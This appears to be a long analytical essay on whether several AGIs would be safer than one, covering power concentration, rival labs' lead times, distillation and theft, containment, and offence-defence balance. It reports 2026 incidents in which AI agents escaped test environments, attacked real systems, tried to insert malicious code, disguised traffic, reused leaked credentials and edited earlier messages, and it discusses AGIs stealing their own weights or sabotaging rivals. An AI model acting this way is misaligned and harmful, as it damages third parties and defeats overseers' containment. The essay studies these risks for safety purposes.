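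Hiding also favors the weaker side. A misaligned AI with 1% of the resources will probably hide until it is ready to attack. An opponent with the other 99% gains little by hiding, and it cannot strike first at an AI it has not found.

Christiano listed these exceptions as problems to solve, so that the assumption would become roughly true. He has since become more worried about the first of them. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the published version of his Hinton Lectures, he warns that a swarm of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. The summary adds that nobody can yet count on any proposed fix for models that cheat and deceive. If so, there may be no aligned AIs to do the copying.

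### What a monopoly would give its owner

A lone AGI that worked as intended could still be dangerous in its owner's hands. Power is now spread fairly widely. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

Much like Kulveit and colleagues, Dean Ball of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that ordinary people have had a say because rulers needed their cooperation, and that AI could end this need. A monopoly on AGI would make matters worse. Citizens of a country that no longer needed them could still flee to a rival state or ask it for help. If one owner controlled the only AGI and used it to dominate every other country, those citizens would have nowhere to turn.

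Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power AI companies have gained (Fortune, 2026). Kokotajlo wrote on 8 September 2026 that if developers do learn to control superintelligence, they will have created "the most intense concentration of power in human history", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In *AI 2040*, a plan his group published in July 2026, a handful of people, or even one, could command the world's only army of superintelligences.

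A second AGI would not necessarily solve this problem. In the 2025 interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo worried about a world that runs on "the values of one to 10 minds", so a few more AGIs would not resolve his concern. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that *AI 2040* calls for several companies in several countries to approach superintelligence slowly and to be open about everything except their models' weights. The plan also spreads computing power and robot production to other countries, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. Kokotajlo wants power to be divided by agreement, and thinks an unrestrained race would concentrate it.

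The result for the five AGIs also depends on their owners. Suppose each AGI has an 80% chance of having an owner who will not abuse it, in addition to its 70% chance of being aligned. The chance that a single AGI meets both conditions is then 56%, and the chance that a majority of the five do is 61%. If only 60% of owners can be trusted, the chances fall to 42% for one AGI and 35% for a majority of five. Distrust of owners can therefore be a reason against having more AGIs, if safety requires that a majority meet both conditions.

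A second AGI may offer protection even if neither owner is good, because bad owners also obstruct each other. Two would-be dictators cannot both rule the world, and each has a reason to defend smaller countries against the other. This is the best argument for preferring two selfish owners to one, although the owners' own subjects may benefit little.

Rose Hadshar, interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi, fears that people may fail to unite against a tiny group taking control, even though almost everyone would lose, including the staff of AI companies that were not in the lead. People who have lost their economic importance have less power to resist, and they may not notice the danger in time if AI has made it hard to know what is true.

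### People as bystanders

A stable balance between AGIs might protect people as little as a balance between great powers protects the villages on their border. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if AGIs fought long, inconclusive wars. They also concede that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single AGI might be safer. Peace could also be bad for people if the AGIs kept it by dividing up what people own.

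Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that weak parties can gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Suppose humanity has 1% of the world's power, the AGIs share the rest equally, and any coalition with more than half gets its way. With four AGIs, humanity decides the outcome when they split two against two. With five, any three AGIs have a majority, so humanity's support makes no difference.

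Real alliances are less mechanical than this. A coalition that expects to win may still want a larger margin, and small states often have something their allies need, such as a port or minerals. People would also begin with much more than 1% of the world's power, because they own the data centres and power stations and run the courts and armies. An AGI that feared a stronger rival would have good reason to seek human help early on, but much less reason once it had its own factories and power supply.

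AGIs might also respect people's property for selfish reasons. If they agreed to rob people, each would have reason to fear that the others would rob it next. Societies could seize the wealth of everyone over 80, and fear of the precedent may be one reason they don't. But that fear deters only those who think the precedent could apply to them. European powers generally recognised each other's property while they took land from people in Africa and the Americas, and AGIs could draw a similar line between themselves and humans.

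## How soon a second AGI would follow the first

How a second AGI could threaten or protect people depends on when it arrives and how far the first has advanced by then. It is best to ask separately how long a lead lasts and how much advantage it gives. There is much better evidence on how long leads last.

### How long leads last now

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Starting with Claude 3 Opus, 17 models had taken the top place by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

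These figures count models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI replaced it with o1, which led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. It therefore usually takes seven weeks for somebody to release a better model, but a company's lead over its rivals can last much longer.

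From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the gap is six months. Open models scored 8 points lower on average, and the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, which suggests a gap of nearly seven months.

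Even this estimate may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to tests whose questions they can see.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. It tests GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

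The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results do not apply to other abilities. The results also don't show how long open models will take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models with unusually large gains in hacking ability in April 2026.

### The gap between the United States and China

The newest estimate of China's lag is from late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that scarcer chips and new barriers to imitation will widen a gap of three to six months to as much as nine. The latest measurement it reports, from Epoch AI, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

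That is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI has found since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results with its own selection of tests. It found that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind, and it judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

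Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, announced in October that the gap had shrunk to 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure comes from one benchmark, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Converting a difference in score into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores tend to bunch together once a test becomes easy for all the models.

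Even when the gap is measured in months, its size depends on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three ways to estimate how far a follower is behind: by the last leading model it matched, by the next one it has not matched, or by a smooth trend. Scaling01 prefers the trend but concedes that it hides sudden jumps.

The date of the comparison also matters, because a follower looks closest to the leader on the day it releases a new model. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

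All these estimates leave out unreleased models. Suppose the leader uses its best model internally for five months before releasing it, while the follower releases its best model after one month. If the releases are four months apart, the follower is eight months behind. The hidden part of the lead could matter most, because a developer can use an unreleased AGI for AI research.

### Routes to a second AGI

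A rival may build its own AGI without copying the first. American companies regularly match each other this way, and four of them made the models that pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth place. The companies are not wholly independent, since researchers change jobs and publish some of their findings, but no company's secrets have kept the others behind for long.

Getting enough chips is a stronger barrier to a second AGI than getting the ideas. Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's supposed advantages in talent, data and electricity do little to close its gap with the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use it to train AI without enough advanced chips. According to Tom's Hardware,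 Huawei's forthcoming processor will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs up to 50 quadrillion.

Rivals can also learn from a released model by **distillation**, training their own model on its outputs. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately extracting capabilities from American models this way. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The accusation is hard to prove in any particular case. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 of being an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond.

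If Graphistry is right, imitation is quick but incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2 only about as good as a model from the previous December. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did badly when AISI and CAISI tested its ability to exploit software flaws. That would make sense if the American models seldom displayed this skill to the public, since distillation can only copy skills that appear in a model's outputs. CAISI notes that its estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Rivals could not imitate an AGI in this way if its developer never released it.

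Theft could produce a second AGI much sooner, because a thief need not wait for the first to be released. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) adds that an AGI might steal itself by copying its own weights to outside computers. The essay claims there is a strong historical record of people copying, leaking and stealing AI models. But its examples are openly released models that users altered, which show how easily people can remove safeguards but provide little evidence of how easily they can steal closely guarded weights. No one can measure the typical delay before a theft, because companies may not notice thefts and have reason to keep them quiet.

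Someone who stole the first AGI's weights would get only the current model. The original developer would still have its chips, its staff and whatever it is training next. If the thief can run only a tenth as many instances, it will fall behind again once instances of the model do most of the research. The thief would gain a dangerous capability immediately, but the theft might not end the original developer's lead.

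Open release gives an AGI to everyone who can run it. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, it planned to publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). AISI notes that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, and that users can often undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Undoing that training in Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200, according to AI Frontiers. Open models can also be cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

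It is less certain whether a developer would publish an AGI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in 2024 that his company would build AGI and make it open source, and DeepSeek representatives have expressed a similar intention. But Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark, its leading model of April 2026. A company that believes it has an AGI may be more reluctant to release it than one still trying to attract attention, and its government may forbid the release.

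### How a short lead could grow

A four-month lead makes a developer's AI twice as capable as its nearest rival's if capability doubles every four months, but 16 times as capable if AI takes over AI research and shortens the doubling time to one month.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives reasons to expect an AI's improvement to accelerate. It defines the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving the system ("optimisation power") divided by how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). People supply most of the effort at first. Once the AI supplies most of it, each improvement helps the AI make further ones, and a developer with enough computers can run more copies of its AI researchers. Progress then accelerates unless the remaining improvements become harder to find at least as quickly as the effort grows.

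Bostrom thinks that if the transition to superintelligence takes only days or weeks, two independent projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time. The leader would have no equal when it became able to dominate everyone else. This is the main way he describes for a project to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it doesn't require the leader to have been far ahead at the start.

Much therefore depends on whether doublings speed up or slow down. The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than the rival if the rival follows the same path four months later and the first doubling takes four months.

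| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | After the leader's first doubling | After its fifth | After its tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 2 | 4.4 | 26 |
| The same | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 25% longer | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the leader completes ten doublings in about 18 months. In the bottom row, it takes about 11 years, and by then the rival has almost caught up.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

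The AI researcher Beren leans weakly towards the view that AI development has diminishing returns. Developers must double training resources for each further fixed reduction in a model's errors. Algorithms seem to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year even though the field has grown rapidly, which suggests that improvements are getting harder to find. Beren's main counterexample is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in computing power, which he thinks did not require investment to grow exponentially throughout. He adds that diminishing returns do not rule out a decisive advantage, because a leading developer might be far ahead of everyone else before its progress levels off.

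AI models already help to train their successors, but this does not show that research has become much faster. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. If the gains from AI's help were already compounding, the line should have started to curve upwards, unless research was becoming harder at the same rate. The evidence is limited, because the index has no natural unit and covers few unreleased models. An acceleration inside one company could begin months before it appeared in the scores.

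Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI followed GPT-5 with five models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, or about one every seven weeks. Beren had assumed that training a successor takes three to six months, so a leader may complete more rounds of improvement than he expected. But the five successors together raised OpenAI's score by only about 8 points, slightly slower than the general trend, and more frequent rounds do not bring an explosion if each achieves less.

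An AGI might avoid retraining by learning as it works. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported little sign of such learning in a new test where models repeatedly played a complicated board game. GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so models may already be improving at this. Beren also expects developers to improve the software around a model much faster than the model itself, since they can rewrite that software without training the model.

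Experiments could still slow research down. Suppose half the time needed for an advance goes to thinking and programming, and half to waiting for experiments and training runs. AIs that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace of progress. A four-month doubling time would become two months, and a four-month lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 4. If waiting took up only a fifth of the time, the doubling time would be 24 days and the same lead would put the leader ahead by a factor of 32. A smarter AI might also need fewer experiments, so both factors could be higher.

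Even a factor of 32 in capability is not enough by itself to defeat rivals. The Epoch Brief summarises an argument by JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions about automated research often go straight from smarter AI to molecular machines and giant structures in space, without analysing how hard these are to build. They want forecasters to state what they assume about AI's abilities and then work through the engineering. A leader that needs a new industry to win will have to build factories, and its rivals may finish their own intelligence explosions in the meantime.

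A cyberattack would avoid most of this delay. Beren imagines a leading AGI entering a rival's computers and deleting the rival's weights, or introducing small errors that make its training fail for no obvious reason. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cyberspace, but suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. Even a lead of a few weeks could then be decisive if the rival's security was poor. Good security makes a second AGI more likely to survive, but Beren points out that it protects a misaligned AGI from a friendly one as well as the reverse.

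## Whether an AGI can be contained once another exists

**Containment** means limiting an AI system to the computers, networks and powers its developer has allowed it. Containing two AGIs is harder than containing one, which is already difficult, because both must stay within their limits and either may interfere with the other. A rival a few months behind may have its own AGI before the first developer has finished testing.

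If an escaped AGI would do much the same harm whoever built it, everyone's safety depends mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose one developer has a 2% chance of letting its AGI escape and another has a 30% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 31%. Halving the careful developer's risk would lower the total by less than one percentage point, while halving its rival's would lower it to 17%. The careful developer may therefore do more good by giving its security tools away than by improving them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) suggests using AI to copy the best laboratories' safety measures to those that lag behind.

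An outside AGI can also attack the containment of another AGI or help it escape. Developers design containment mainly to withstand the system they are testing, which starts with little knowledge of its surroundings and few tools. An outside AGI may have plenty of both. The OpenAI agent that consulted an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 is a very mild example, since the chatbot only answered a question. But a contained system with even one open connection can get help from another AI without that AI's owner knowing.

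Competition gives developers a reason to loosen containment deliberately, because an AGI that can't reach the internet or act without approval is safer but earns less and learns more slowly. A hostile AGI elsewhere gives them a much stronger reason. A defending AGI has to be inside a power company's network to find an intruder there, and it can't wait an hour for permission to stop an attack that takes ten minutes. Its owner may therefore have to stop containing it so that it can fight the hostile AGI.

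### Escapes from test environments in 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, other organisations looked for escapes of their own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but an error in the set-up left them connected. Neither of the first two victims Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion.

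That review missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer may therefore not know for months that it has failed to contain an AGI.

The same contractor, Irregular, built all four tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports a similar incident with Irregular, in which OpenAI's models mistakenly received internet access and broke into a real website. So escapes at different developers are not fully independent. A weakness at a shared supplier could let two AGIs escape at about the same time, when each would be most useful to the other.

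In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lost control of some agents in a test it ran 122 times. It found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions it counted, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, though Axios notes that they all belonged to a few connected patterns of behaviour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI said in its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

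AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the tests had begun three days earlier. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* adds that one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge. It also left behind login details that different agents found and used in later runs, so one escaped system can evidently help the next without any plan between them.

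Both organisations had made misbehaviour more likely by asking the models to carry out attacks and switching off safeguards that normally block them. AISI had also deliberately given its agents internet access and, according to the legal news service Out-Law, had not told them what they must not do there. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt by the developers. That is hard to believe of AISI, because it is a government body that doesn't sell models and a stunt would risk its reputation for security.

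It is less clear what the models believed they were doing. In July, Anthropic thought they had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers edited a record of the Mythos 5 incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

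Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar conclusion about the AISI incident. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models. In Anthropic's own replication, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how far the result applies to real systems.

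The incidents are weak evidence about how often an AGI would escape. Anthropic had three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about two in every 100,000, while 8% of AISI's runs went wrong. The difference probably comes more from how each organisation set up its tests than from the models. The models were also not trying to escape. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between instances and no attempt to evade oversight in its incidents, although an agent in AISI's test did edit its earlier messages after people complained about them publicly. An AGI that wanted to escape would choose when to act and hide its tracks much better, but a developer who thought it had such an AGI would presumably take more care to check that it had no internet access.

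The incidents are much better evidence about people's ability to contain AI. Three of the organisations that know most about dangerous AI failed to contain systems that few people would call AGIs, and in the Anthropic incidents the models needed only basic techniques against their victims. AISI has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That standard will be harder to meet as models improve. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant progress in simulated attacks with many steps. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models got out by finding a previously unknown flaw.

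### Attack, defence and the scale of investment

Once an AGI has escaped, safety depends on whether anyone can stop it. The **offence-defence balance** is how much money, time or intelligence a defender needs to withstand a given attack. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) measure it by dividing the defender's investment by the smallest investment with which an attacker could expect a given degree of success. A higher ratio favours the attacker. For example, if an attacker needs $1 million to defeat defences that cost $25 million, the ratio is 25.

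There is a separate balance for each kind of attack, and it can change as both sides spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a simple model of software flaws. A program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to know

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

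| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker would have to find to expect one the defender missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |

At first, greater effort on both sides helps the attacker, because the two mostly find different flaws. In the second row, the defender has made 25 times the effort that the attacker needs. As both sides' effort grows further, the defender fixes so many of the program's flaws that few remain to attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where a small army leaves gaps but a large enough one can hold the whole front. They think it may also apply to drone swarms, but probably not to missile defence.

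This gives some hope that AIs which are very good at finding flaws will eventually make software safer. But a defender facing an AGI may need to remove nearly every flaw. Even in the last row, an attacker who makes the same effort has a 99% chance of finding the one flaw that remains. If a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe, defenders have to find them all, and keep up with the new ones that programmers and their AIs introduce. Attacks that need several flaws at once are easier to prevent. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear plant, used four. An attacker who needed any four flaws would fail if the defender left only three.

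The table also assumes that both sides improve together, which they won't if one AGI is months ahead of the other. Suppose the better system finds 90 flaws and the weaker one finds 10. An attacker with the better system can expect to know 81 flaws that the defender has missed, while an attacker with the weaker system can expect to know only one. Whether attackers or defenders first get access to a powerful model may therefore matter more than whether the technology favours attack in the long run.

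Similar training would help the defender here. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender is more likely to have already repaired whatever the attacker discovers. The monoculture LeCun complains about would thus have the advantage of making each AGI better at anticipating the others' attacks. An AGI's owner would be especially well placed to defend against a stolen copy, provided the owner looked for flaws first.

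AI is already strengthening defence. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Reported Breach of High‑Risk Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla confirmed Claude Mythos helped it fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Nobody knows how many flaws are left. Mozilla has removed 90% of them if Firefox had 300 to begin with, but fewer than 3% if it had 10,000, in which case an attacker with an equally good model could easily find others. The same article reports that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised use of Mythos through an outside company, so defenders may not have had the model to themselves for long.

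Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, think AI doesn't inherently favour attackers or defenders. The same ability to recognise patterns can help detect an intruder or help one avoid detection. But they think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Restricting access to a model doesn't solve this, since it keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers.

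Tabarrok argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) that new technologies have seldom given attackers the upper hand, and that fears about the next one should take this into account. Part of his evidence is that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-term trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that deaths do not measure the balance. This seems right. Nuclear weapons greatly favour the attacker, yet no state has used one in war since 1945, because the victim could retaliate. A rogue AGI with no cities to retaliate against may be harder to deter.

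### Whether obedient AGIs could stop a rogue one

Suppose there are several obedient AGIs and one that has escaped. LeCun expects the obedient ones to win. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks that in many cases they would not, even if very capable. He argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that attack may be easier than defence, that the obedient AGIs may lack resources, and that people may not trust them enough to let them act.

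This mistrust can be reasonable. Suppose an owner thinks a rogue AGI elsewhere has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Giving the owner's own AGI wide powers would cut this to 2% if that AGI is aligned, but there is a 15% chance that it isn't and would cause a catastrophe itself. Releasing it would therefore raise the overall risk to about 17%, so a prudent owner keeps it contained, even though it is probably aligned and would have helped. The owner should release it only if the danger from outside rises above 17%, by which time it may be too late to help. Better ways of verifying alignment would let the owner act sooner.

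A rogue AGI doesn't have to wait for anybody's approval. A comment by Max Ra on another of Byrnes's posts lists its other advantages: it can steal, lie, and start wars or pandemics, and it need not reconcile the wishes of many people. Law adds to the imbalance, otto.barten and Martin argue, because the people who own a defensive AGI are liable for what it does. They compare the legal forms it could take:

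- A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little elsewhere.
- A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only once somebody has broken the law.
- An army or a secret service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war.
- An AGI that runs or advises a government can do whatever the constitution permits, but people would need to be very sure of its alignment.

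A rogue AGI could therefore win if it broke no law until it was too strong to stop, or if it worked from a country that refused to act. But the law also helps defenders, who can raise money openly, call on the authorities and speak to the public with some credibility. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub, the website where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted.

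In the simplest case, the developer of the rogue AGI also wants it stopped and gives the defenders permission to stop it. The law is a serious obstacle only when the developer supports the AGI's bid for power or doesn't believe it is dangerous. Governments can also pass emergency laws, and often do once a threat is obvious. Caution and mistrust seem likely to last longer than the legal obstacles, because people can recognize an emergency without knowing which AGI they can trust.

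Byrnes doubts that better network security, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. He sees only a few ways out, all of them extreme:

- Somebody could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI.
- People could rely on friendly AGIs that they are unable to correct or switch off.
- After a catastrophe, the world might build an enormous system of defence against all AGIs.

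He thinks none is likely. The second would remove the delays caused by caution, but it would require a confidence in an AGI's alignment that cautious owners don't have.

### Biology, computers and persuasion

The answer may also depend on how the rogue AGI attacks. In their review, otto.barten and Martin estimate the balance separately for several kinds of attack, four of which appear in the table.

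| Kind of attack | Who has the advantage now | What AI could add to attack | What AI could add to defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Attackers, strongly | Faster creation of new pathogens | Early detection and rapid countermeasures |
| Cyber | Attackers, moderately | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Automatic repair and mathematically verified software |
| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps attackers | Propaganda on a huge scale | Tools that check claims and trace their origin |
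| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments made to fit one person's weaknesses | Personal advisers that detect manipulation |

The review describes these estimates as speculative and acknowledges that it was written with help from AI, which readers criticised. The ratings are best read as informed guesses, but they do show what one would need to find out in each case. In cybersecurity, much depends on how quickly people install security patches. In biology, it depends on whether a new disease would spread faster than people could detect it and produce a vaccine.

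Biological attacks look harder to defend against than software attacks. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a repair can reach millions of computers overnight. The number of possible pathogens is vast, and people cannot update the human body as they update software. One countermeasure in the review, a vaccine that spreads from person to person, might be fast enough, but it would reach people who had not consented to it. Buterin's air filters and germ-killing lamps don't depend on identifying the disease first.

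The "single domain theorem", as otto.barten and Martin call it, holds that if attackers can win in one domain, and winning there is enough to take over, the whole defence fails, however well it does elsewhere. This is almost true by definition, and it resembles the "there is at least one" clause in Tyre's formula for pre-emption. It is harder to establish whether winning in any one domain would be enough. A plague might kill most people but leave the AGI without anyone to run its power stations, and an AGI that controlled the world's computers might lose that control if people unplugged them.

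The usual remedy is to have several layers of defence, so that one catches what another misses. In one fictional example, an AI that manages deliveries passes its safety tests and secretly spreads copies of itself through its customers' networks. It is discovered when independent monitors notice the unusual traffic. The story shows how layers are supposed to work, but its ending is invented, and the victims of Anthropic's models did not notice in time.

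Suppose four layers of containment each stop 80% of attacks, independently of the others. Only one attack in 625 would get through all four, but an AGI that made 1,000 attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. Layers that share a weakness do worse. Anthropic found that its monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's claim that it was in a simulation misled the monitor as well. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

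### Making attackers run the greater risk

After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it said it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. The calculation with 1,000 attempts follows the same logic, but it assumes the attacker can keep trying, and a failed attack may reveal who the attacker is. An attacker who must stay hidden through a long operation also has to be lucky at every step. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step of the 32-step attack that AISI used in its tests, an intruder would complete it unseen only 19% of the time.

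Defenders could make attacks unattractive by placing sensors throughout a network, keeping the attacker unsure of what will be detected, and responding thoroughly to even a single alarm. A large attack should be easier to notice than a small one, since it touches more systems and involves more participants who might give it away. Attempts to hide can also arouse suspicion. In AISI's incident, the first alarm came when an agent tried to disguise its internet traffic.

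The risk of detection would not deter an AGI that already expects its developer to replace it, but detection would still help people defeat it if they could respond before the AGI achieved its goal. Malicious code from one of Anthropic's models ran on 15 computers within about an hour, before an automatic system removed the code. An hour is short by human standards, but an AGI might need much less time.

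In a comment on otto.barten and Martin's review, Herd thinks defences of this kind could hold off an AGI but not a superintelligence that invents weapons and strategies nobody has prepared for. He estimates that these defences would make people safer for months or years, not permanently. If he is right, defenders should aim to hold out long enough for governments to control who builds the next AGI.

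## Whether developers and states can agree to limit the number of AGIs

Governments could control who builds the next AGI by agreeing that nobody will, or that only some may. Whether the agreement would hold depends largely on what each side would do if it were sure the other was keeping it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would still race, so somebody has to enforce the agreement. In a **trust dilemma**, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, so they need only enough confidence in each other. The tables show one state's payoffs in each case.

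| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better only if the rival is very likely to race. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. It should therefore hold back if *q* is more than one ninth, or about 11%.

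The payoffs in the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman (2024), who argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the beliefs motivating a race to superintelligence imply such a dilemma.

### From the case for racing to the case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman start from the familiar belief that the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. They think the case for racing also assumes that states understand this and care most about their own survival.

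Since such an advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The leader would be safe from this if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader could try to hide the project, but a rival would probably notice the enormous data centres. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

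A decisive advantage also requires a very rapid leap in ability, which would leave little time to adapt control methods designed for weaker systems. An AI that could defeat every army would be a mortal danger to its owner if it stopped obeying. If the United States gained this advantage and the AI did obey, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so American democracy could end.

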